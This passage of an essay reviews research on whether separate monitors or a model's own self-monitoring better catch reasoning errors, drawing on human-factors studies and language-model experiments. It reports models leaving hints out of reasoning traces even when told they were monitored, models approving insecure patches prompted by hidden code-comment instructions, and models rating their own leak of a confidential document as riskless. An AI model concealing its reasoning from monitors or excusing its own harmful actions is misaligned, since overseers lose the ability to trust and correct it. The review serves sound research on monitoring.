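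A fresh view can also make problems harder to notice. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) reviewed incidents from a range of natural settings to find out how people first become concerned that something is going wrong. The incidents didn't fit earlier theories, which held that discrepancies build up until they cross a threshold, partly because the cues were sometimes subtle and depended on context. For example, a reading may be alarming only to someone who remembers what it was ten minutes ago. A monitor with no history would miss such a cue, and so might a monitor like the one in *Meta-R1*, which waits until certain words become frequent enough.

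### Commitment to a failing choice

Research on investment decisions gives better evidence about personal stakes. In Staw's (1976) *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which division of the company to fund, learned how it had performed, and then decided how much more to give it. Others made only the second decision, after being told that a different officer had made the first. The students responsible for the first investment gave that division significantly more money than the others did when the investment had failed, but responsibility made no difference when it had succeeded.

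Both groups in the experiment had the same information about the company, and the newcomers differed only in not having made the choice that failed. A similar monitor would read the solver's whole history and still judge it better than the solver could, because the monitor hadn't made the decisions.

Later results make the effect look less dependable. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to repeat it with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists mixed results for a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility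 reduces escalation.

Even where responsibility for a decision increases escalation, outsiders may escalate too. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility for the decision and bad results both increased escalation, but neither was necessary for it. A person who inherits a failing project can therefore also keep funding it. Staw's result suggests having someone other than the original decision-maker handle later decisions. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this advice in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it.

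These studies suggest that removing the stake sometimes helps, though how much varies with the setting. The case is weaker still for language models. A manager may defend a bad investment to protect her reputation or her opinion of herself, whereas a language model has only its earlier text to be consistent with. Whether that has a similar effect needs to be tested on models. Fixation is a closer parallel, because early text can influence how a model later interprets the evidence without any pride.

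Adding a second person doesn't guarantee good monitoring. Airline pilots divide their work much as a solver and a monitor do, with one flying while the other watches and reads out checklists. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, report from observations of crews that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people generally assume. This doesn't refute the argument from perspective, because the monitoring pilot is hardly outside in any of the three senses. She has sat through the same flight, hopes for the same landing and had much the same training.

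### Shared blind spots and a goal of its own

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the solver's narrowing doesn't affect the monitor. Even if the monitor avoids that narrowing on a given run, it may still make the same mistakes as the solver.

Woods and colleagues distinguish fixation from simple lack of knowledge. A fixated operator could have read the cues correctly, and will usually find the answer obvious once someone points it out. A fresh view can help with fixation, but not when nobody present knows what the reading means. A monitoring model may share the solver's gaps in knowledge, because language models often learn from much the same public text and developers sometimes build both models from the same family. In *Meta-R1*, for example, the solver and monitor both derive from Qwen models. If the solver gets a problem wrong once in ten attempts, the failure was probably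 specific to that run, and a fresh session has a good chance of catching it. But a monitor with similar training may well accept an error that the solver makes every time.

A monitor that shares gaps with its solver can look better in testing than it will be in use. Suppose a solver makes 20 errors in 100 tasks, and its monitor catches 90% of the errors in a test set taken from other models. The developers would expect 2 errors to get through. But if half of the solver's errors come from the shared gaps, and the monitor catches only 10% of those errors, it misses 9 of these 10 errors and 1 of the other 10, so 10 errors get through instead of 2.

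Some problems would mislead even a monitor with no history. The review describes "garden path" problems, in which strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer and weaker later ones point to the right answer. Because the misleading cues are in the problem itself, a monitor that reads the question afresh but reasons the same way as the solver will probably make the same mistake.

A monitor with a different background might avoid the solver's mistakes, but different experience can also cause errors. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) examined five crews of licensed operators in a simulated plant, in situations where the written procedures weren't enough. The crews showed confirmation bias, and some also made mistakes because they applied knowledge of their own plant to the simulated one, which was different. Similarly, a monitor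 trained on one solver's traces may misinterpret the behaviour of another solver.

The monitor also has a goal. Engineers have to tell it what to look for, and if they tell it to find problems, then finding problems is its task. By the argument's own first step, that should narrow what it attends to. It may treat an unusual but sound method as an error, or a justified second check as a loop. Repeated checks make even a low rate of false alarms expensive. If a monitor wrongly objects to good work on 3% of its checks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 checks is

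1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

Each false alarm may disrupt reasoning that was going well. *Behind Human Error* describes the same difficulty in people. Operators can miss important evidence if they never shift their attention, but if they shift it constantly, they may never form a coherent picture of what is happening.

Engineers can reduce the problem by asking the monitor for an accurate estimate instead of a list of faults, as Qian and colleagues did when they had Jev return a probability. The monitor still has a goal, but that goal doesn't favour bad news over good. A monitor with a different goal from the solver's still has a narrow focus, but a different one, so it should catch some errors that the solver misses and miss some that the solver would have caught. Training can remove this difference. If developers reward the monitor whenever the solver finishes a task, the monitor learns to favour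 finishing too, even if its context is fresh.

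## The case for building metacognition into one model

The monitors described so far depend on what the solver writes, proposes or reports. Supporters of built-in metacognition argue that the solver is best placed to judge its own work because it isn't limited to this information. They add that judging a line of reasoning takes much the same skills as producing one, and that a single model is cheaper and simpler to run.

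Current models may still evaluate themselves poorly. If their internal states contain the information they need to do this well, training might enable them to use it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that another model can't learn by studying its behaviour. They asked models hypothetical questions about their own short responses. For example, a model might see the start of a sentence about the year 1931 and have to predict the second character of the continuation it would write. It couldn't reason aloud or write the continuation first. They then gave it the same opening in a separate session and checked the prediction against the continuation it wrote.

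In one experiment, a model was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model was trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on kinds of task not covered in training. If only the examples mattered, the two should have done about equally well, or the more capable one should have done better.

Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself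 was only 0.8 points.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour better.

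Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then reads off the property it has to predict. That would explain why the method failed on longer responses. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. This is a problem for the built-in view, because monitoring matters most when the solver writes a lot.

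The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Predicting this behavior is closer to a monitor's job than predicting the second character of a word.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection. Differences in training may make one of two models better at predicting itself without any introspection. Binder and colleagues tested pairs of models in both directions, so greater general ability can't explain their result. But a model might still learn more from examples of its own behaviour because they match its existing tendencies.

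The models in *Looking Inward* predicted their behaviour in one session and produced it in another, so their advantage in predicting it came from their weights, not from access to the session doing the work. A separate monitor running on a copy of the solver should therefore have the same advantage. The experiment supports using the same model to solve and monitor more than it supports doing both in one session.

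### Information that doesn't reach the text

A model's hidden states are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Researchers can look for information in them with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the numbers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, used probes to find out whether reasoning models register that a problem has no answer. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including the solver from the trigonometry run. Their mathematics problems had flaws such as a missing quantity or an undefined operation. They trained a probe for each layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. It has the form

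p(unanswerable) = σ(θ · x)

where *x* is the hidden state, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. On new problems, they averaged the probe's output over all the tokens written so far. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most of the models it was above 80% by the end.

This probe detects whether a question has an answer, not whether the model's answer is correct. It would not catch the wrong value for sec(π/6), since that problem was answerable. By the end of a trace, the model may also have written that something is missing, and a monitor could then read this in the text. Researchers built and ran the probe outside the model. Its accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the solver may not be able to use it.

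There is better evidence that models leave things out of their written reasoning. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models answered questions that came with hints. They mentioned the hints in only 20.7% of their reasoning traces, but when asked afterwards, they confirmed seeing them in 1,896 of 1,908 trials. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate of mentions only to 21.8%.

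The paper calls this deliberate omission, which the data don't establish. A model can answer the follow-up question by looking back at the prompt, so its "yes" doesn't show that the hint affected its reasoning. An outside monitor that receives the prompt can also see the hint, but it can't tell from a trace that doesn't mention the hint whether the solver relied on it.

If the solver's hidden states contain relevant information that its text lacks, a monitor that reads only the text has a ceiling. Suppose 100 traces all end in equally confident answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and nothing in the text separates them. The monitor has to treat them alike, so its AUROC on this group is 0.5 however capable it is. Now suppose that the hidden states show a sign of doubt in 30 of the wrong traces and 6 of the right ones. A judge that scored traces by the absence of this sign would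 reach

0.9 × 0.75 + ½ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.825

The ceiling applies to monitors that only read the solver's text. A monitor that recalculates sec(π/6) can find the error even if the solver was fully confident. Engineers can also give a separate monitor access to the solver's hidden states, though this makes the system less modular. The access argument therefore counts against text-only monitors, but it doesn't establish whether the solver or a second system should use the fuller access to judge the work.

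### The same skills for both levels

According to the argument from shared skill, thinking about one's thinking is ordinary thinking with a different subject. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, apply this idea to the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of the parts that many theories of human-like minds share. In the model, perception and long-term memory put information into a working memory. On each cycle, the system tests the contents of working memory and selects one action. Laird and colleagues call a series of these steps reasoning.

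Laird and colleagues contrast two designs. One follows Nelson and Narens and adds special modules on top of cognition to observe and adjust it. Their own design has no new modules. Information about the system's thinking goes into the same working memory as information about the task, and the system reasons about both in the same way. To make this possible, they add three things:

- a report from each module on its current state, such as a failed memory search or low confidence in a result;
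- a memory of past episodes, so that the system can reconstruct how it reached its present position;
- a way to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one.

One of their examples is a player of the word game Wordle who thinks of "tripe" as a possible answer. The player remembers that the word is uncommon, but it also feels very familiar. The player reasons that an uncommon word would feel familiar only if it had been an answer before, and discards it. Although that conclusion is about the player's own memory, reaching it takes no special kind of reasoning.

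In another example, a robot putting leftovers away closes the refrigerator after each item, then has to reopen it for the next. When it later recalls the episode, it notices that it keeps returning to the same situation and learns to leave the door open. Minsky gave the B-brain the job of detecting this kind of loop, but here the system detects it by itself. However, the robot reviews its work only because an instructor tells it to do better. Laird and colleagues also acknowledge that a system may be unable to examine its own thinking during routine work, when its working memory holds only the task and it has no spare time. With their design, a system could reason about itself once prompted, and an outside monitor could provide the prompt.

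The proposal is a framework with no experiments on language models, and it fits them only partly. A language model's context works somewhat like a working memory and keeps its earlier reasoning as a record of the episode. But the model has nothing that obviously corresponds to the framework's reports on each module's state. Unless someone trains it to turn its hidden states into usable statements, it may have to infer its condition from its own text, as an outside reader would.

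*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) also holds that the two levels differ in what the reasoning is about. Its agent uses a language model both to plan how to divide a task and to carry out the parts, but splits this work across separate contexts. Across four benchmarks, the agent beat the best competing design by an average of 24.8%. The paper attributes the other designs' failures to putting too much into one context. This supports using the same skills for both levels, but is evidence against keeping all the work in one context.

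Upreti and colleagues disagree with Laird and colleagues about the structure. They argue that an agent needs a distinct layer above its task loop to monitor a whole run, because an agent that reflects and retries usually corrects one answer without regulating the rest of the run. They also cite MIRROR, a test of sixteen models from eight laboratories, in which the models' knowledge of their own abilities often failed to carry over to new areas. The layer they describe could still run on the same model as the task loop.

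A single model is also simpler to operate. It has already processed the problem and its own reasoning, so it can check itself by writing a few more tokens, while a separate monitor has to read the text first. A single model also doesn't have to summarize its reasoning for another model, which could lose information. Self-monitoring still uses tokens, so a fair comparison would give both designs the same token budget.

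### Training a model to forecast its own attempts

*Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models* (Kim, Jang and Yang, 2025; since retitled *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*) presents MASA, a method for training self-knowledge directly. MASA adds a second exercise to ordinary reinforcement learning. For each mathematics problem, the model makes 16 attempts at a solution and, under a different prompt, 16 forecasts of how those attempts will go. Each forecast gives the length of a solution, the share of attempts that will succeed, and a list of the mathematical ideas that a correct solution will use.

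The forecasts earn their own reward, the average of three scores. The length score is 1 if the predicted length falls between the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise. The difficulty score is

0.01^|predicted success rate − actual success rate|

so it is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls quickly as the error grows. The third score is the fraction of the listed ideas that appear more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones. Ideas that the problem itself mentions don't count, so the model can't earn reward by copying them.

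Suppose the correct solutions to a problem run from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens and three-quarters of the attempts succeed. A forecast of 4,000 tokens and a 50% success rate scores 1 for length and 0.01^0.25, or about 0.32, for difficulty. If three of the forecast's four listed ideas are more common in the correct solutions, it scores 0.75 for ideas. The total reward is (1 + 0.32 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.69. Scoring the forecasts requires no second model or human grader, because they are checked against the model's own attempts.

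Kim and colleagues also use the forecasts to save computing time. Their form of reinforcement learning compares the attempts at each problem with one another, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A version called MASA-efficient runs the forecasts first and skips problems confidently forecast to be trivial or impossible. It also abandons any attempt that runs to more than twice the predicted length and adds the listed ideas to the prompt as hints. Early forecasts are unreliable, so these measures start at step 120 of 314. Until then, the system also trains the model on its better forecasts, after correcting any wrong lengths and success rates.

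With Qwen3-8B, MASA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.2%. On AIME 2025, a hard competition, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 26.5%. The gains of 6.2% and 19.3% given in the abstract are relative increases, equal to about 3 and 4 percentage points. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the average rose by only 1.4 points. Qwen3-8B also improved by about one point on logic and science tests and about half a point on coding, none of which was part of its training.

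MASA-efficient reached the accuracy of ordinary training 1.28 times as fast. It took 35 hours, compared with 52.5 for full MASA, and its average accuracy was 0.4 points lower. The rule for skipping problems was fairly inaccurate, with an F1 score of 0.485 out of 1. F1 combines the share of skipped problems that deserved skipping with the share of problems deserving it that were skipped. The rule for abandoning long attempts scored 0.836. The model only loses some practice when a problem is wrongly skipped, so the skipping rule can be useful without being very accurate.

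"Meta-awareness" is too strong a name for what this training provides. The model makes its forecasts from the problem alone and doesn't observe its own reasoning, so the method gives it no way to notice that it has written "Wait" two hundred times. Most of the improvement also seems to come from the least introspective forecast, the list of mathematical ideas. Knowing which ideas lead to a correct solution is knowledge of mathematics as much as self-knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, this list accounted for over two-thirds of the variation in performance gains, and the forecasts of difficulty and length accounted for much less.

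MASA also partly separates the two levels. Kim and colleagues say that earlier methods mixed control with reasoning and that the two often interfered with each other, so they give forecasting its own prompt and reward. MASA uses the same weights for both jobs, in separate contexts.

### Judging whether an answer is right

The access argument would be most useful if a model could detect its own errors better than any outside observer could. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of them would be right on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The study used about 10,000 examples for training and about 3,500 new ones for testing.

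When the predictors could read the models' answers, Qwen judged both sets more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. To remove that advantage, they had the predictors judge from the question alone. The two then predicted either model's success about equally well. In one comparison, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

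Those last figures are weak evidence of equal self-knowledge. Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would score about the same. Two predictors could get the same score even if one was much better at ranking Llama's answers by how likely they were to be correct. But the comparison in which both models could read the answers is still a problem for the access argument, because the solver did worse than a model with more knowledge.

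Xiao and colleagues then trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models. It predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, against 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama 3.1 8B's records. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. Training on many models' records worked better than training only on those of the model being judged, which favours an outside monitor trained on a broad set of records. They also report that this model beat Llama 3 70B's own confidence by 0.265 in AUROC, but that result compares a trained predictor with an untrained one.

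*Looking Inward* and *Generalized Correctness Models* conflict less than they seem to. What a model will write depends on the model, so its own weights are a good guide to its answer. But whether the answer is true also depends on the world, which, as Binder and colleagues point out, a model can't access directly. A solver may detect that it was close to choosing another answer and still be unable to tell which of the two is right.

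Supporters of built-in metacognition can reply that Xiao and colleagues tested only one way of using self-knowledge. Llama judged its answers by rereading them in response to a new question, which may miss signals present only while it was writing. The evidence on untrained self-judgement is mixed. The metacognition survey by Liu and colleagues cites some studies that found reflective behaviour resembling metacognition and others that found models far from giving useful confidence judgements. A solver may also judge its own actions too favourably, an effect called self-attribution bias.

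### The gap between knowing and acting

Even an accurate self-judgement is useful only if the solver acts on it. *Answering the Unanswerable* gives examples of two ways models fail to do so. In one, a model invents the missing information and produces a complete solution. In the other, a model is asked about an operation that the problem never defines. It writes that the problem may lack enough information, then writes "Wait" and repeats the same sentence until it runs out of tokens.

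To test whether the models could recognise that a question was unanswerable, the researchers interrupted their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating the same reasoning, it could then correctly answer that it didn't know. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the question, but this test was easier because the prompt stated that the question was unanswerable and asked only why.

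The gap exists outside mathematics too. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models assessed a nodule as requested but omitted a critical finding that was also present in 91% of radiology cases. Given an open instruction, models could report signals they left out when they had a specific task. Some of those reports were false alarms (GPT-4o reported a signal in 36% of cases where there was none), but every model could still distinguish cases with a signal from cases without one. The omission resembles the narrowing described in the argument from perspective, and giving the same model a different instruction reduced it.

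Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how much training narrows the gap between detecting missing information and declining to answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters declined to answer 63.6% of unanswerable questions, up from 21.1%. But it detected the problem in its reasoning on 77.8% of them, so it still answered at least 18% of the questions where it detected missing information. The proportion was almost the same for a smaller DeepSeek model, which detected the problem in 64.7% of cases and declined to answer in 52.7%.

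Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, has the model examine what the question provides and write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before trying to solve it. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and decline. In training, the model earns a point for acting on its verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. It earns another for declining an unanswerable question or solving an answerable one, and loses a point for declining a question it could have answered. Without that penalty, it could score well by declining every question. Gu and colleagues report that, after this training, the models declined in nearly all the cases where they had detected missing information.

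This is good evidence that the gap isn't an inherent weakness of single models, at least for missing premises. During training, a second language model judged whether each response had declined to answer, but the finished solver works alone. However, like the forecasts in MASA, the solver's verdict comes before it starts working on the problem. That verdict can't help when the solver discovers a missing condition halfway through or keeps checking after it has the answer.

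*Answering the Unanswerable* tests a different remedy that does operate while the solver is working. A system tracks the solver's hidden states and, when these suggest that the question is unanswerable, encourages the solver to say so. With the solver from the trigonometry run, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 62.0% to 60.9%. The system uses information from inside the solver, as the built-in view recommends, but the decision to intervene is made outside it.

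Noticing that something is missing is also a narrower skill than noticing that something is wrong. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a problem that requires a total in dollars but includes no price. When the only addition to the question was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that the total couldn't be determined. When the addition was an invented price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered 42 without comment. That answer is defensible if the price is taken as a supposition, but in a reading-comprehension test, models sometimes wrote that "the passage states" a premise that appeared only in the question. A solver trained to check whether it has enough information could judge such a question answerable, correctly follow that judgment, and answer from an unsupported premise.

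## Whether an outside monitor sees errors the solver misses

If working on a task distorts a model's view of its work, the model should judge the same work differently when it reads it as an outsider. Researchers can test this by keeping the work fixed and changing only where it appears in a conversation, or which model reads it. Most of these tests use graders that judge finished work, not monitors that intervene midway. They are still relevant to monitors, which also have to detect an error before they can act on it.

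### The same action in three places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used these labels to present an action to a model in three ways:

- same turn: the model acts and rates the action in a single reply;
- previous turn: the action is in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating;
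- fresh context: a new conversation starts, and the action is part of the user's message.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action as safer or more correct when the action appears in the model's own turn than when it appears in the user's.

The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, the models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means the chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. The bias raised the scores of failing patches, which a monitor is meant to catch, more than those of working ones.

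Self-attribution had larger effects in the safety tests. In one, hidden comments in the code contained instructions to write insecure code, and self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve the resulting patch. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

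Telling the model outright that it had written a patch made little difference. In a fresh context, "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" produced average ratings within about half a point of each other. Placing someone else's work in the model's turn usually had little effect on coding tasks too. When Claude Sonnet 4 saw GPT-5's patches presented as its own earlier replies, its AUROC was still 0.99. The bias was strongest when the model had really produced the work and was still in the conversation where it did so. (It also appeared in some computer-use scenarios with actions written in advance.)

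These results support placing the monitor outside the solver's context. A different model avoided the bias too, but GPT-5 did just as well on its own patches in a fresh context. The previous-turn result also suggests that finishing the task isn't enough to remove the bias. The model had finished the patch and was asked only to judge it, yet it recovered just 3 of the 10 AUROC points it had lost.

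When Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could think before rating risky code, the bias didn't consistently change either.

The experiments used short, simple tasks, so they don't show how large the bias is after hours of work. The bias also didn't appear for every model on every task. Only the code-correctness task had an objective answer. On the other tasks, a gap between two ratings shows inconsistency but not which rating was right. The AUROC of 0.99 suggests that the failing patches were easy to recognise, and in practice they often won't be.

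Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples, often written by other models. These tests can overstate how well a model monitors itself. For example, a monitor might score 0.99 on such a test but only 0.89 on its own work.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured whether models correct an error, where Khullar and colleagues had asked for a rating. He planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. In his simplest example, a model that reads "1 + 1 is 3" in the user's message objects and gives the right answer. When the same sentence is in its own reply, it stops there without correcting it. The size of the blind spot is

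1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The measure is 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, and 0 if the error's position makes no difference. Since the model can correct the mistake in one position, a lack of knowledge can't explain its failure to do so in the other.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

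Reasoning models had much smaller blind spots. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the solver from the trigonometry run, answered trivial questions correctly 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in the model's own reply, a blind spot of 0.49. Its blind spot was 0.13 on school word problems and almost zero on a harder set of mathematics problems. A conventional chat model built on the same base had blind spots of 0.83, 0.97 and 0.89 on the three sets. The 70-billion-parameter reasoning model was slightly better at correcting errors in its own reply than in the user's message on two of the three sets.

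Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In most datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two of the datasets built from reasoning models' output, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The trigonometry solver wrote the same word 242 times, so the habit that reduces the blind spot may also cause some of the overthinking.

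These results support the built-in view because they show that a single model can often find its error without a second model or a fresh context, as long as something prompts it to look. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern in the hidden states that depends on whose turn contains the error. Shifting the hidden states away from the "own reply" side made the models correct more of their errors, even though the text hadn't changed.

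But Tsui's main test uses planted errors, and Khullar and colleagues found that much of the bias disappeared when the work came from someone else. A reasoning model might catch a planted error partly because it is unlike what the model would have written, and still miss its own errors. That could be why reasoning nearly removed the blind spot in Tsui's study but didn't reliably reduce the bias in Khullar's, although the tasks also differed.

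Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, which he treats as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch. The low rate also suggests that changing where an error appears has limited benefit, since some of the missed errors probably reflect gaps in knowledge that a fresh session of the same model also has.

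### Cross-Context Review and its second version

A fresh session is an easy remedy to try, and *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. The table gives the reviews' F1 scores for finding the planted errors, as percentages.

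| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The paper's first version reported that a fresh session given only the work beat all three alternatives, and that the ranking held in every run. The second version withdraws the ranking claim because the fresh session came first only in run 1. It also excludes the third run of the single same-session review. The script that created the result files already contained 92% of that run's findings word for word, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output.

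The excluded run had the lowest score of the three, at 19.4. The fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review was statistically significant with that run included, but without it the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The advantage over a fresh session that also saw the original request isn't significant either (p = 0.057). Only the advantage over a second review in the same session remains significant (p = 0.004). So a fresh session seems the better place for a second review, but the study doesn't establish that a fresh session beats a single review in the original session.

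Even this narrower result is uncertain. The records of the remaining runs are transcriptions, with no raw output to check them against. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the scoring program compared keywords with a Korean answer key, which could have favoured either set of reviews. Because the errors were planted, the same-session reviewer was not checking mistakes it had made itself, so the study may understate the value of a fresh context. Reviewers found fewer than 30% of the errors in every condition.

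### Resuming a long project or starting afresh

Distance may matter more when a solver has been working for hours. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild whole programs from their documentation. The agents could run the original program and compare its output with their own, but could not see the tests used to score them. After 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, the experimenters copied the code and had one agent resume its existing conversation while another started with an empty one, which they cleared again every three hours.

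Fresh sessions were ahead of resumed ones over the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The largest difference came when GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding delta, a program that displays differences between files. The resumed session's notes listed a single unfinished item, syntax highlighting, and the agent checked nothing else for the first hour. After six more hours, it had passed no additional tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of options and inputs, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

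The two approaches ended close together in the other five comparisons, including the one with GPT-5.6 Sol on delta. In that comparison, the agent had put nearly all its code in one file, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that the structure of inherited code may limit what a fresh session can achieve. They chose the three programs deliberately and ran each setup only a few times, so the delta result is a case study.

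The fresh agent in the study had the same weights and training reward as the resumed one and was trying to finish the same program. Starting without the earlier context was enough to break the fixation. However, the fresh agent was a second solver rather than a monitor. A monitor might have noticed that the resumed session was checking only one feature, but nobody tested whether a warning would have made that agent check others.

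### What a fresh reviewer doesn't know

A fresh context removes useful information as well as misleading information. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured this loss. The title refers to a Google workflow in which an "elephant" develops a software design in a long conversation with a person, and "goldfish" with no memory of that conversation review the design.

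Farrag took 47 public design documents and had a model plant nine defects in each. Three left out a decision that the developer had agreed to, and three contradicted an agreement recorded only in the conversation. For example, a developer asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specifies five minutes. Someone who reads only the design can understand it and still approve the wrong timeout. The other three defects were visible in the document itself, such as a claim of ten events beside a list of twelve.

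Two reviewers using the same Claude Opus model then read each document three times, always in a new session. One also received the drafting conversation, which the prompt presented as that reviewer's own earlier exchange.

| Type of defect | With the conversation | Document alone |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with an agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

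The second row only confirms that the setup worked, because Farrag had rejected any conflict that a reader could detect from the document alone. The omissions are more informative. A reader can often tell that something is missing, but rereading doesn't help much when the document contains no clue. In the 140 cases where two document-only readings had missed an omission, a third reading caught it 11 times, while the reviewer with the conversation caught it 121 times. The advantage also held in conversations about five times as long, where the important decisions were a much smaller part of the text.

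On visible defects, the conversation made no appreciable difference. This needn't contradict the evidence that history biases a reviewer, because the conversation was scripted and the reviewer had neither taken part in it nor written the design. The study shows that reading a history needn't harm a reviewer's judgement, but Farrag notes that measuring the effect of having produced that history would require a comparison with a real authoring session. The study relies on model judges to decide which defects each review found. In a small extra test with 11 real defects, the reviewers with and without the conversation found 3 and 4 respectively, too few to tell whether the conversation made a difference.

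Engineers have to decide separately whether the monitor should start a new session and what it should read there. A monitor that checks for departures from an agreement needs a record of the agreement, though it may not need the reasoning that followed. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the fresh agents had the earlier agent's notes, which may be why they could start quickly without repeating its work. Farrag suggests giving reviewers a short record of decisions, but didn't test this.

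### Whether a different model adds anything

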